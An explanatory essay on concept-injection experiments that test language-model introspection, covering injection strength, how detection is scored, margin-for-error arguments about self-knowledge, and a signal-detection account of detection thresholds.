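# How Strongly a Concept Must Be Injected Before a Language Model Reports It

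## How a concept is injected and how detection is scored

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a language model can report on its own internal workings. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the numbers the model is computing with, then asks whether it detects anything. The researcher knows which concept was added and can check the model's report against it. Lindsey (2026) introduced the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. The best of them reported and correctly named the concept on only about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings.

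Detection depends largely on the strength of the injection. The Claude models typically denied noticing weak injections, and strong ones left their answers garbled or dominated by the concept. The models succeeded at intermediate strengths, which varied by concept.

### Layers, the residual stream and logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that many of these experiments use, has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its values at a particular layer and token the activations. Layers also contain attention, a mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to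 later ones. If a researcher changes the residual stream at layer 37 on one token, the change affects the layers after 37 on that token, but not the earlier layers, and reaches later tokens through attention.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. The difference between two logits determines their tokens' relative odds, so if "Yes" scores 2 points above "No", it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. The model usually draws its next token at random according to these probabilities. The same injection can therefore produce a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next, so the results are rates over many trials.

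### One trial, step by step

The researcher first needs a vector for the concept. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the model's reply. The same recording for 100 baseline words (desks, jackets, gondolas and so on) gave a mean, and the concept vector is the difference:

v = activations for "bread" − mean activations for the baseline words

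The subtraction removes what all such prompts share, including the request format and the model's readiness to answer. The resulting vector should mostly represent bread, though Lindsey cautions that a vector may carry unintended meanings.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, but other papers vary it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens of the prompt instead of using only the last token's. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "Here is a word: bread" and averaged over the tokens of the word itself. Two papers that both inject "bread" are therefore injecting somewhat different vectors, whatever strength they choose.

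Next comes the injection. At the chosen layer, the researcher replaces the residual stream h with

h′ = h + α·v

where α, the injection strength, is simply the number that multiplies the concept vector. Researchers normally inject at the layer from which they took the vector. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread over the whole depth of each model.

The model reads a short scripted conversation. The user says he is a researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's mind, and that he will do so on half of the trials and leave the other half as controls. The script has the model reply "Ok." The user then begins trial 1 by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the line break just before "Trial 1", after the model has read the explanation with its activations unaltered, and continues on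 every later token, including those in the model's answer. Control trials use the same text without an injection.

Small details of this prompt can affect the results. Macar and colleagues got no false reports on control trials when they varied the trial number from 1 to 10, but some numbers outside that range caused false reports. For example, "Trial 30" reliably caused Gemma to report detecting apples.

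Finally, a second language model grades the answer. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and passed an answer only if it was coherent, affirmed an injected thought and named the right concept. The affirmation also had to come before the concept word or together with it, because a model that has already written the word can detect the injection by reading its own output. In one answer under an "amphitheaters" injection, the model denied any injected thought, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported a detection.

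Judges treat broken answers differently, which partly determines where detection seems to fall off at high injection strengths. Macar and colleagues count a garbled answer as a "no". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, drop garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers before computing a rate. Suppose 100 strong injections yield 50 garbled answers, 20 coherent reports of an injection and 30 coherent denials. The detection rate is 20% under the first rule and 40% under the second.

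Hahami and colleagues do not use a judge in their yes/no test. They subtract the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES" at the start of the answer. With no injection, the difference was −3.96 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which makes "NO" about 52 times as likely as "YES". They subtract this baseline and check whether the injection raised the score. A trial can therefore count as a detection even if the model would still have written "NO".

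### Four rates

Macar and colleagues define four rates that cover most of what later experiments measure.

| Rate | Trials it covers | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injected | A report of an injection, whether or not it names the concept |
| False positive rate | Control | A report of an injection |
| Introspection rate | Injected | A report of an injection and the right concept |
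| Forced identification rate | Injected, with the start of the answer already written | The right concept |

For the last rate, the researchers start the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it continue. The rate then measures only the model's ability to name the concept, regardless of how likely it is to say yes.

Suppose a model reports an injection on 40 of 100 injected trials, names the right concept on 25 of those 40, and reports an injection on 2 of 100 control trials. Its detection rate is 40%, its introspection rate is 25%, and its false positive rate is 2%. The other 60 injected trials are misses. Its forced identification rate could be higher than any of these, because the prepared opening also lets the model name concepts on trials where it would otherwise have denied an injection. Lindsey's 20% is an introspection rate, so it is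 not comparable to another paper's detection rate.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a model that always answers yes detects every injection. Macar and colleagues therefore credit a model with introspective awareness only when its detection rate exceeds its false positive rate. Signal detection theory uses the two rates to calculate separate measures of the model's sensitivity, d′, and its criterion for answering yes.

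The detection threshold for a concept at a given layer is the injection strength α at which the model reports half of the injections.

### Why α = 4 can be a large push or a small one

Thresholds from different papers cannot be compared by their published values of α, because α only multiplies v, and the length of v differs between papers.

Macar and colleagues inject the raw difference vector. In Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 these vectors have an average length of 4,664, so α = 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long. Hahami and colleagues first shrink or stretch each vector to a length of exactly one, so that α = 4 adds a vector of length 4. The first push is several thousand times as long as the second, yet even that comparison says little until one knows how long the activations are in each model. A push matters in proportion to what it is pushing against:

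relative size of the push = α × length of v ÷ typical length of h

An invented example shows both effects at α = 4.

| Invented set-up | Length of v | Typical length of h | Length added | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: raw difference vector | 50 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| B: vector of length one, same layer as A | 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| C: vector of length one, different model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

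In set-up A, the added vector is twice as long as the activation it is added to. In B, it is a twenty-fifth as long as the activation, so the researcher would need α = 200 to match the relative strength in A. C also scales the concept vector to length one, as B does, but its activations are so short that the vector added at α = 4 is again large relative to them.

According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), an added vector of the same length is a large push in one model and a negligible one in another, and the lengths of the raw vectors differ more than a hundredfold between layers. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) set the strength as a multiple of each token's activation length instead of keeping it constant.

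The ranges of α in the literature reflect these choices more than any difference in how the models behave. Lederman and Mahowald used raw vectors and tested strengths from 3.5 to 6 in a Qwen model and from 3 to 11 in a large Llama model. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used vectors of length one and tested strengths from 1 to 250.

Rubin and colleagues offer the scale that is easiest to interpret. They define α = 1 as a push exactly as long as a typical activation at the layer where it is applied. They measured a typical activation length of 2.464 at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, so they convert the α = 5 that Hahami and colleagues used there to about 2.03 on their own scale.

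This conversion has limits. As Rubin and colleagues acknowledge, two pushes of equal relative length may not disturb the computation equally, because direction also matters. In the Gemma experiments, the raw vectors' lengths had a standard deviation of 982, so at the same α = 4 some concepts got a much longer push than others. The model did not detect the longer vectors more often; the correlation between length and detection rate was weak and slightly negative (−0.15). A threshold given as a value of α therefore holds only for a particular concept, model, layer and recipe. Across papers, it is safer to compare the shapes of the curves and the order in which effects appear as α rises.

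### Why detection is the harder test

Correctly naming the injected concept is easier to explain away than detecting that a concept was injected. The bread vector comes from activations in which the model was about to talk about bread, so adding it back raises the logits of "bread" and related words, whatever the question. Macar and colleagues note that nobody should be surprised when the model writes "bread" after a researcher adds a bread direction at a late layer.

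Lindsey illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would in almost any answer to that question, and the stimulation then leads it to say "love". The sentence is true, but the model could have produced it without having registered anything about its own state before the last word.

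Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this kind of worry "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when an intervention changes an internal state and also produces an accurate report of that state by a route that does not depend on it. They consider thought injection the only existing experiment that effectively rules this out. It does so by asking a yes/no question about whether a concept was injected. The bread vector contains information about bread but not about having been injected, and nothing in the sum h + α·v marks which part came from outside. To answer "yes" on injected trials and "no" on control trials, the model therefore has to compute something further, such as whether its activations fit the conversation so far.

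The argument has a gap, because a vector that carries no information about injection could still push the model towards answering "yes" to any question. Experimenters have to rule out this yes-bias separately.

Lindsey sets four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet before it demonstrates introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state were different.
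- Internality: the influence runs inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered a fact about its state, beyond merely putting the state into words.

The trial addresses the first three fairly directly. The researcher knows the right answer, controls the model's state, and fails any answer that names the concept before reporting the detection. The fourth is why the researcher asks whether there is an injected thought before asking what it is. Lindsey concedes that the evidence for the fourth is indirect, because a correct "yes" suggests that the model represented something about its own state, but the experiments do not locate that representation.

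## What margin-for-error principles say about knowing one's own states

According to a margin-for-error principle, a person knows that a condition obtains only if it also obtains in all sufficiently similar cases. Suppose someone judges by eye that a tree is over ten metres tall, and it is 10.01 metres. She is right, but she doesn't know that the tree is over ten metres, because she would have judged the same of a 9.99-metre tree. The philosopher Timothy Williamson extended this point to the mind, arguing that people are sometimes in no position to know even what they themselves are feeling.

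The margin-for-error principle always concerns knowledge of a particular condition. In concept injection, "an injection is under way" and "I would report this injection" are different conditions, and their boundaries lie at different injection strengths. The principle can seem to fit without this distinction, because a model near its detection threshold reports an injection on some runs and denies it on others, as one might expect of a system at the limit of what it can know about itself.

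### The cold morning

Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, traces the argument to a puzzle about perception that fascinated him as a student. In a row of rods ordered by length, the differences can be so small that nobody can tell any rod from its neighbours by eye, though anybody can tell the first from the last. In a 1992 article he used such limits on discrimination to motivate a margin for error on knowledge, and he later noticed that the reasoning applied to a very wide range of conditions. He published the general version in *Cognitive homelessness* (1996) and then in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). A cognitive home would be a realm in which nothing is hidden from us, as Descartes took his own mind to be.

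Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Someone who is in a position to know something will know it if she does what she can to settle the question. Berker points out in *Luminosity Regained* that having hands is clearly not luminous, since a blind and paralysed person might have hands and be unable to tell. Being in pain and feeling cold look like much better candidates.

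Now imagine a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into moments t₀, t₁, … tₙ, a millisecond apart (if dawn is at six, n is 21.6 million). She warms so slowly that she notices no change from one moment to the next. The argument has five premises:

1. Start: at t₀ she feels cold.
2. End: at tₙ she does not feel cold.
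3. Luminosity: if she feels cold at tᵢ, she is in a position to know at tᵢ that she feels cold.
4. Attention: if she is in a position to know at tᵢ that she feels cold, she does know it.
5. Margin: if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.

She feels cold at t₀, so by Luminosity and Attention she knows at t₀ that she feels cold. Margin then implies that she feels cold at t₁. Repeating the argument for each later time shows that she feels cold at tₙ, which contradicts End.

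Start and End follow directly from the story, and Attention nearly does. Berker mentions the worry that a millisecond is too short to make up one's mind, but longer gaps between the moments avoid this problem. So we must reject either Luminosity or Margin, and Williamson rejects Luminosity.

*Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) reports how Williamson distinguishes this argument from the paradox of the heap, which "proves" that a single grain is a heap by removing grains one at a time. The premise "if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next" would lead to paradox. Margin is weaker because it applies only when she knows that she feels cold, so its instances form a chain only if one adds Luminosity.

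Margin also rules out self-knowledge in fewer cases than talk of homelessness suggests. Let tₖ be the last moment at which she feels cold. Margin implies that she doesn't know at tₖ that she feels cold, since she no longer feels cold a millisecond later. But it allows her to know this at every earlier moment, and at tₖ she may well still believe, correctly, that she feels cold.

The same argument applies to any condition that can fade by small steps. Pain can subside gradually, and the appearance of a computer on the desk can fade as one's eyesight blurs. The only exceptions might be trivial conditions, such as those that always hold or never hold.

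### From safety to a margin

Many people find Margin plausible at first, but a defender of luminosity can say the same of Luminosity. Williamson therefore supports Margin with a requirement called safety: a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it. Someone who correctly guesses what number a friend is thinking of does not know it, since she could easily have made the same guess while the friend had another number in mind. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, imagines a prankster who projects rain onto a screen outside a window. Someone who looks out during a real shower correctly believes that it is raining, but she does not know it, because she would have believed the same had the rain just stopped.

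A belief is safe only if it is true in every sufficiently similar case in which the person holds it. At tₖ the woman believes that she feels cold, and she does. If she still believes it a millisecond later, when she no longer feels cold, then her belief at tₖ is not safe, because the same belief is false in a very similar case.

But she may not go on believing that she feels cold. If her belief stops exactly when the feeling does, she never believes it falsely. One could fill this gap in the argument by assuming that whatever she believes at one moment she also believes at the next. That assumption really is a heap premise, and it implies that she still believes at noon that she feels cold.

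A stronger version of safety would directly imply Margin. It would require that what one believes be true in all similar cases, even those where one doesn't believe it. Weatherson thinks this is the wrong requirement and gives a good example. Someone guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438. Because this is true in every case, the guess meets the requirement even though it isn't knowledge.

### If the feeling and the belief cannot come apart

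Selim Berker's objection builds on this gap. Some philosophers hold that certain mental states are constitutively tied to beliefs about them. On this view, part of feeling cold, for someone who is paying attention, is believing that one feels cold. The belief then cannot outlast the feeling. Williamson's argument requires that it can, which means the argument assumes this view is false, though defenders of luminosity will readily adopt it. Weatherson gives a physical example, a character called Mr Davis, in whom a single brain state is both the sensation of cold and the belief that he is cold, so the two end together.

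Srinivasan answers in two stages. She first sets the tie aside and looks at how people's dispositions to believe work. Someone who believes that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles has some disposition to believe the same of a jar of 999, even if she doesn't actually form that belief. Likewise, if the woman believes at tₖ that she feels cold, she could easily have believed it with the sensations she has a millisecond later. If she no longer feels cold by then, that belief would have been false. This possibility makes her actual belief at tₖ unsafe, even if she in fact stops believing she feels cold as soon as she stops feeling cold.

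Berker had considered a similar premise and thought that applying it repeatedly led to an absurd result, in which a person feels scorching hot but believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan does not find this absurd, since prolonged psychological priming might produce such a person. She considers the case too remote from an ordinary morning to threaten anyone's knowledge.

If the tie holds, though, nobody could have the later sensations and still believe that she feels cold. In the second stage of the argument, Srinivasan therefore follows Williamson in using degrees of confidence instead of outright belief. On this version, one knows something only if it is also true in similar cases where one is slightly less confident of it. The woman's confidence sinks gradually all morning. A millisecond after tₖ, she is almost as sure that she feels cold as she was at tₖ, but she no longer does. So she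 did not know at tₖ that she felt cold, whether or not the tie holds.

Berker thought this demanded too much. He imagined a subject whose feeling of cold falls from 50 units at dawn to −50 at noon. Her confidence that she feels cold falls in step with the feeling, and drops below the threshold for belief exactly when she stops feeling cold. Berker doubted that anyone could be more reliable. Srinivasan replies that such a subject is a poor judge. Someone whose confidence that a glass is at least half full matches how full it is will be 20% confident when the glass is only a fifth full, which is obviously less than half. Srinivasan then describes a far better judge, who watches glasses drain. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway mark, then rises sharply to 80%, the threshold for belief, as the glass reaches it. Even this judge is 79%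 confident just before the glass is half empty, when the claim is still false. If she were making several independent decisions at that moment, she would probably act on the falsehood in some of them.

It is harder to show that the better judge lacks knowledge than Srinivasan allows. More important here, she concedes that a creature could have luminous states if its confidence jumped straight from low to high at the boundary, but she claims that people's confidence does not change this way.

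That makes the argument partly empirical, and researchers can investigate it in a language model. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, give a definition that nearly fits this case. They define confidence in a claim as the objective chance, across nearby cases, that the agent relies on it in practical reasoning. This differs from betting odds. In their example, Billy knows that a bag holds 99 red balls and one black one, and he thinks it 99% likely that the next ball will be red. He still pays a dollar for a ticket that wins $1,000 if the ball is black. He is therefore not relying on the ball being red, so his confidence in their sense is zero.

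Goldstein and Waxman use this definition, and no safety premise, to argue against luminosity. Just inside a condition's boundary, the condition holds in some nearby cases and not in others, so a reliable agent will rely on it in only some of them. If knowledge requires high confidence, that agent does not know that the condition holds, even though it does.

A model that samples its words at random likewise has some chance of answering "yes" at each injection strength. The comparison is loose, because answering "yes" is not the same as acting on it. But if that chance rises smoothly with α, the model lacks the jump that would exempt it from Srinivasan's argument.

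### Beliefs about beliefs

Williamson meant his argument to cover beliefs as well as feelings, but Julio De Rizzo argued in December 2025 that it does not simply extend to beliefs.

He starts with a related argument about knowing that one knows. Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree, which is 666 inches tall. He knows that it is not 1 inch tall. He also knows that if it were 2 inches tall, his eyesight would not let him know that it was not 1 inch tall. If he sees the logical consequences of what he knows, and always knows that he knows it, he can work out that the tree is not 2 inches tall, then that it is not 3, and so on until he knows that it is not 666 inches tall. But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. The contradiction disappears if "knows" is replaced with "believes" throughout. Magoo then ends up with the mistaken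 belief that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is possible because people can believe falsehoods.

De Rizzo then reruns the cold morning with "she believes that she feels cold" in place of "she feels cold". The confidence version requires her confidence that she has this belief to fade gradually, but on some accounts of how people know their own beliefs, it would not. She might have no confidence that she has the belief until she has it, and then be fully confident, which is the kind of jump Srinivasan thought unrealistic for feelings. Or her confidence that she has the belief might always equal her confidence that she feels cold. De Rizzo compares a mind of that second sort to a display that always shows a thermometer's current reading. It would be odd to fault the display at 20 degrees because the thermometer will show 21 a little later. He grants that the psychological evidence for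 either pattern is inconclusive. The comparison also assumes that the display never lags or misreads, and it is disputed whether minds contain anything like that.

### A state that comes from outside

When the state is a vector that a researcher adds, a constitutive tie helps very little with the question of whether an injection is under way. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes calling a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Lindsey's grounding criterion is also causal. Causal links can fail, and this one often does, since models usually deny weak injections. In those trials, the vector is present and the researcher has asked about it, but the model does not report it, which would be impossible if the tie were constitutive.

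Weatherson separates beliefs that are the sensation itself from judgements that come from inwardly perceiving it, and he accepts that Williamson's argument may well succeed against the judgements. A report of an injection belongs with the judgements, because the vector enters at one layer and whatever produces the "yes" has to detect it later in the computation.

A defender of luminosity could reply that "an injection is under way" describes what a researcher and her code are doing, not a mental state. It is more like having a drug in one's blood than like feeling drowsy. A fairer test would use a condition like "bread is on my mind". A tie between that condition and the model's inclination to report it is more plausible, since adding the bread vector is nearly the same as making the model more inclined to talk about bread. This reply seems right, but it only defends the luminosity of having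 bread on one's mind, and the yes/no question asks whether an injection is under way.

Safety requires reliability, so we can read "the model knows" as "the model answers correctly and could not easily have answered wrongly". The argument therefore doesn't require models to have beliefs in any rich sense.

### Where the boundaries lie on the strength scale

To apply the principle, we hold the concept, layer, model and prompt fixed and vary only α. We also need the strength above which the condition holds and the distance m within which two strengths count as similar. The model cannot know that the condition holds if it fails at some strength within m of the actual one. The table uses invented values of 4 for the detection threshold and 0.5 for m.

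| Condition | Holds when | Model cannot know that it holds when |
|---|---|---|
| An injection is under way | α > 0 | 0 < α ≤ 0.5 |
| The injection is stronger than a reference of 2 | α > 2 | 2 < α ≤ 2.5 |
| The injection is stronger than a reference of 4 | α > 4 | 4 < α ≤ 4.5 |
| I would report this injection | α > 4 | 4 < α ≤ 4.5 |

In the standard trial, the model must say whether an injection is under way. The correct answer is yes at every strength above zero, so the principle rules out knowledge only at strengths close to zero. At a strength of 4, the nearest case without an injection is eight margins away, so the model can know under the principle. If it wavers at that strength, the cause must be something else.

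Even at weak strengths, the margin-for-error principle explains less than it seems to. A model that denies a weak injection does not believe there is one, so it cannot know there is one, because knowledge requires belief. The principle adds only that a "yes" at that strength would be correct by luck. Missed weak injections are therefore consistent with the principle, but also with any theory on which sensitivity has a limit.

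Widening m to 4 would bring the threshold back in, since every strength the model usually fails to detect would then count as similar to no injection. But ignorance would extend from zero to the threshold instead of clustering around it, and the model would be no better placed at 1 than at 3.9. The move is also circular, because it takes the margin from the detection data and then uses it to explain them. Srinivasan discusses a similar complaint against Williamson, that judging which cases are similar may already require judging what one knows. She can accept this because two moments a millisecond apart are so evidently alike, but it is not evident that strengths of 0 and 3.9 are alike to a model.

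In comparisons of strength, by contrast, the researcher sets the boundary by choosing a reference strength. She could inject a concept at that strength, inject it again at another, and ask the model which injection was stronger. When the two strengths are close, the model cannot know whether the second was stronger. This region of ignorance falls on the detection threshold only if she sets the reference there, at 4.

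Because a model's answers vary from run to run, "I would report this injection" can be taken to mean that the model reports injections of this strength on more than half of runs. The boundary of this condition is the detection threshold by definition. A model might report 52% of injections at strength 4.1 and 48% at strength 3.9. If it cannot tell those strengths apart, a margin-for-error principle implies that it cannot know whether it meets the condition at either one.

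Researchers have tested models on similar questions, though not about injections. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict properties of their own behaviour on hypothetical prompts did so better than other models trained on the same facts about them, which suggests some self-knowledge of the relevant sort. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence mixed. For instance, when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

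Here the constitutive tie becomes a serious possibility again. The same computation might produce both a model's disposition to report an injection and its opinion about whether it would report one, much as De Rizzo's display follows its thermometer. The grammar result is a reason not to assume this. Still, Berker's objection is strongest for this condition, whose boundary is the detection threshold by definition. The standard trial tests a different condition, since a wrong answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" is wrong about whether an injection is under way, not about whether the model would report one.

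### Ignorance without error

The principle limits what a model can know, but its answers near a boundary can still be true. At a strength of 0.3, well inside the region of ignorance in the table, a model does not know whether an injection is under way. Over 100 injections at that strength, a model that always answers "yes" is still right 100 times, one that answers at random is right about 50 times, and one that always answers "no" is never right.

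Predicting an error rate from the model's ignorance requires an account of how the model answers when its evidence is inconclusive. Signal detection theory provides one by giving the model a criterion for saying "yes". Without such an account, a cluster of misreports at the threshold would not count for or against the margin-for-error principle, and neither would the absence of one.

### Can a model know that a trial is clean?

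"Nothing is being injected" is true only at α = 0. If very weak injections count as similar cases, some will fall within any margin, however small. A model could then never know that a clean trial was clean, even if it answered every control trial correctly.

Perhaps we should accept this limit. Nobody can tell by eye that a rod is exactly a metre long, though many people can tell that it is not two metres long. Similarly, a model might know that there is no injection stronger than 0.5 without knowing that there is none at all, and that would be enough for most purposes.

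Another response is to deny that very weak injections are similar to clean trials in the relevant sense. Safety concerns what could easily have happened, which depends partly on the experiment. Lindsey used strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so an injection at 0.01 would never have occurred. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the case for margins fails where the quantity has the same value in all close cases. If α is exactly zero in every case close to a clean trial, the margin argument gives no reason to deny that the model knows the trial is clean. But the same reasoning also favours knowledge of weak injections. If the weakest injection used is 1 and the margin is 0.5, no injected trial has a clean one within its margin, so there is no longer a reason to predict that the model will be ignorant of injections near zero.

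Williamson gives a reason to treat clean and injected trials differently. Someone under a perfect illusion of having hands cannot tell that she is not in the normal case, but people in the normal case may still be able to tell that they are not under the illusion, because they know that they have hands. Similarly, a model may be able to rule out injection on a clean trial even if it cannot rule out that a weakly injected trial is clean. It is hard to say, though, what the model has on a clean trial that corresponds to the hands. It seems to have only the absence of anything unusual, which is almost the same under a weak injection.

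Under a plain safety condition, with no margin, an answer counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Suppose a model correctly answers "no" on a clean trial, but the experiment also includes weak injections that the model denies. If those trials count as similar, the correct "no" could easily have been false, so it is not knowledge, even if the model's false positive rate is zero. If the researcher drops the weak injections, the same "no" may become safe, although nothing in the model has changed.

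## What signal detection theory predicts at each injection strength

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. Psychologists first applied it to perception, and later to memory, medical diagnosis and jury decisions. Unlike a margin-for-error principle, the theory predicts how often a model will report an injection at each strength.

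Signal detection theory represents what an observer registers on each trial as a single number, the evidence. The observer answers "yes" if the evidence exceeds a criterion. The evidence varies from trial to trial even when there is no signal, so it sometimes exceeds the criterion anyway and produces a false positive. A signal raises the evidence on average, but on some trials the evidence still falls short of the criterion and the observer misses the signal.

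*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. With a lower cut-off, she would catch more of the children who have the disorder but also misdiagnose more of those who don't. To do better on both counts, she needs a checklist that separates the two groups more clearly.

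### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory measures these two things separately. Let H be the detection rate on injected trials and F the false positive rate on clean ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A proportion p of the area under the curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The function Φ converts a position back into a proportion.

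Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence on injected and clean trials, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell injected trials from clean ones. The second measure, c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages, and it is positive if the observer leans towards "no".

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the evidence averages 0 without a signal and 2 with one, and the criterion is 0.5. The observer says "yes" on 93.32% of signal trials and 30.85% of trials without a signal. Since z(0.9332) = 1.5 and z(0.3085) = −0.5, the formulas give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

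Language models with similar sensitivity can have different criteria. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples.

### The detection curve

The prediction for each injection strength assumes that the evidence on clean trials has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an injection of strength α raises the mean by kα without changing the spread. For a given concept, layer, model and prompt, k is the evidence added per unit of strength. The model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds its criterion, λ, which is measured from the clean mean.

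On an injected trial, the random part of the evidence must therefore exceed λ − kα. The proportion of the bell curve above that point is Φ(kα − λ), so

P(yes) = Φ(kα − λ)

Setting α to 0 gives the false positive rate, Φ(−λ). Sensitivity at strength α is d′ = kα. The model reports half of the injections when kα = λ, so the detection threshold is α = λ/k.

The table works this out for invented values, λ = 2.5 and k = 1.25, which put the threshold at α = 2.

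| Strength α | Says "yes" | Wrong about whether there is an injection | Two identical trials get different answers | Wrong about whether α exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 11% | 89% | 19% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.6% | 1% | 0.6% |

A low detection threshold can come from high sensitivity or from a lax criterion. If λ fell to 1.5 in this example, the threshold would drop from 2 to 1.2 and the false positive rate would rise to about 7%, but the model would be no better at telling injected trials from clean ones.

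LaMagna, Umino and Solessio found this problem in seven mice trained to report dim flashes (*Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, 2024). When they calculated each mouse's threshold from how often it reported a flash, corrected for guessing, the thresholds varied 13-fold and correlated strongly with bias. When they instead used the flash intensity at which d′ = 1, the thresholds varied only sixfold and did not depend on bias. In the example, d′ = 1 at α = 0.8, whatever the value of λ.

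Comparing strengths by c can also mislead. In the signal detection model, c = λ − kα/2, so c falls from 1.25 at α = 2 to 0 at α = 4. It falls because the midpoint from which it is measured moves. λ stays the same, so the language model has not become more biased toward answering "yes". λ can be calculated directly from the false positive rate F, as −z(F).

### Where errors peak, and where answers are least consistent

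In the standard trial, the miss rate is highest at the weakest injection strengths and falls steadily as α rises, including around the detection threshold. This is true for any positive k and any λ. The prediction concerns the rate of errors, so the number of errors could still cluster around the threshold if a researcher ran most of her trials there.

The model's answers are least consistent at the threshold. If the model answers "yes" with probability p, the variance of its answer is p(1 − p), and two identical trials get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Both are largest at the threshold, where p = ½. The model is wrong less often at α = 2 than at α = 0.5, but its answers are far less predictable, because at α = 0.5 it gives the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

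In the last column of the table, the question is whether the strength exceeds 2. The evidence and the criterion are the same as before, but "yes" is now wrong at 0.5 and 1, where it used to be right, so errors peak at 2.

Errors would peak at a strength of 2, the boundary in the question, even if the model's criterion were badly placed. Suppose the model required evidence of 3.75, so that it said "yes" half the time at α = 3. It would wrongly answer "no" on 89% of trials just above a strength of 2, and on 50% at 3. Its answers would be least consistent at 3, because inconsistency peaks where the model says "yes" half the time. In the standard trial the boundary is at zero, so errors peak far below the strength at which answers are least consistent.

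People and language models respond inconsistently to identical trials for different reasons. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, a study of human perception, showed people identical stimuli twice and attributed any change in their answers to internal noise. A language model's answers vary because each token is sampled randomly from its probabilities. Lindsey ran repeated trials at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, the model always writes the most likely token, so identical trials would get identical answers at every injection strength.

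At temperature 1, if the model can only answer "yes" or "no", the chance of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. If x rises in proportion to α, this chance follows an S-shaped curve very close to Φ, so misses and inconsistency follow the same pattern.

### The best possible detector

So far k has been an arbitrary number. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) derives the value of k for an ideal detector, which has full access to the activations and knows which vector to look for.

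They suppose that, over prompts like the current one, the clean activations h scatter around a mean μ in a bell-shaped cloud. A covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. An injection moves the whole cloud by αv without changing its shape. For any given false positive rate, the test that catches the most injections is to calculate

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and say "yes" when s is high enough. Engineers call this a matched filter. It subtracts the expected activations from the observed ones, h′, and measures how far the remainder points along v. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and vᵀ is v written as a row, which makes the product a single number.

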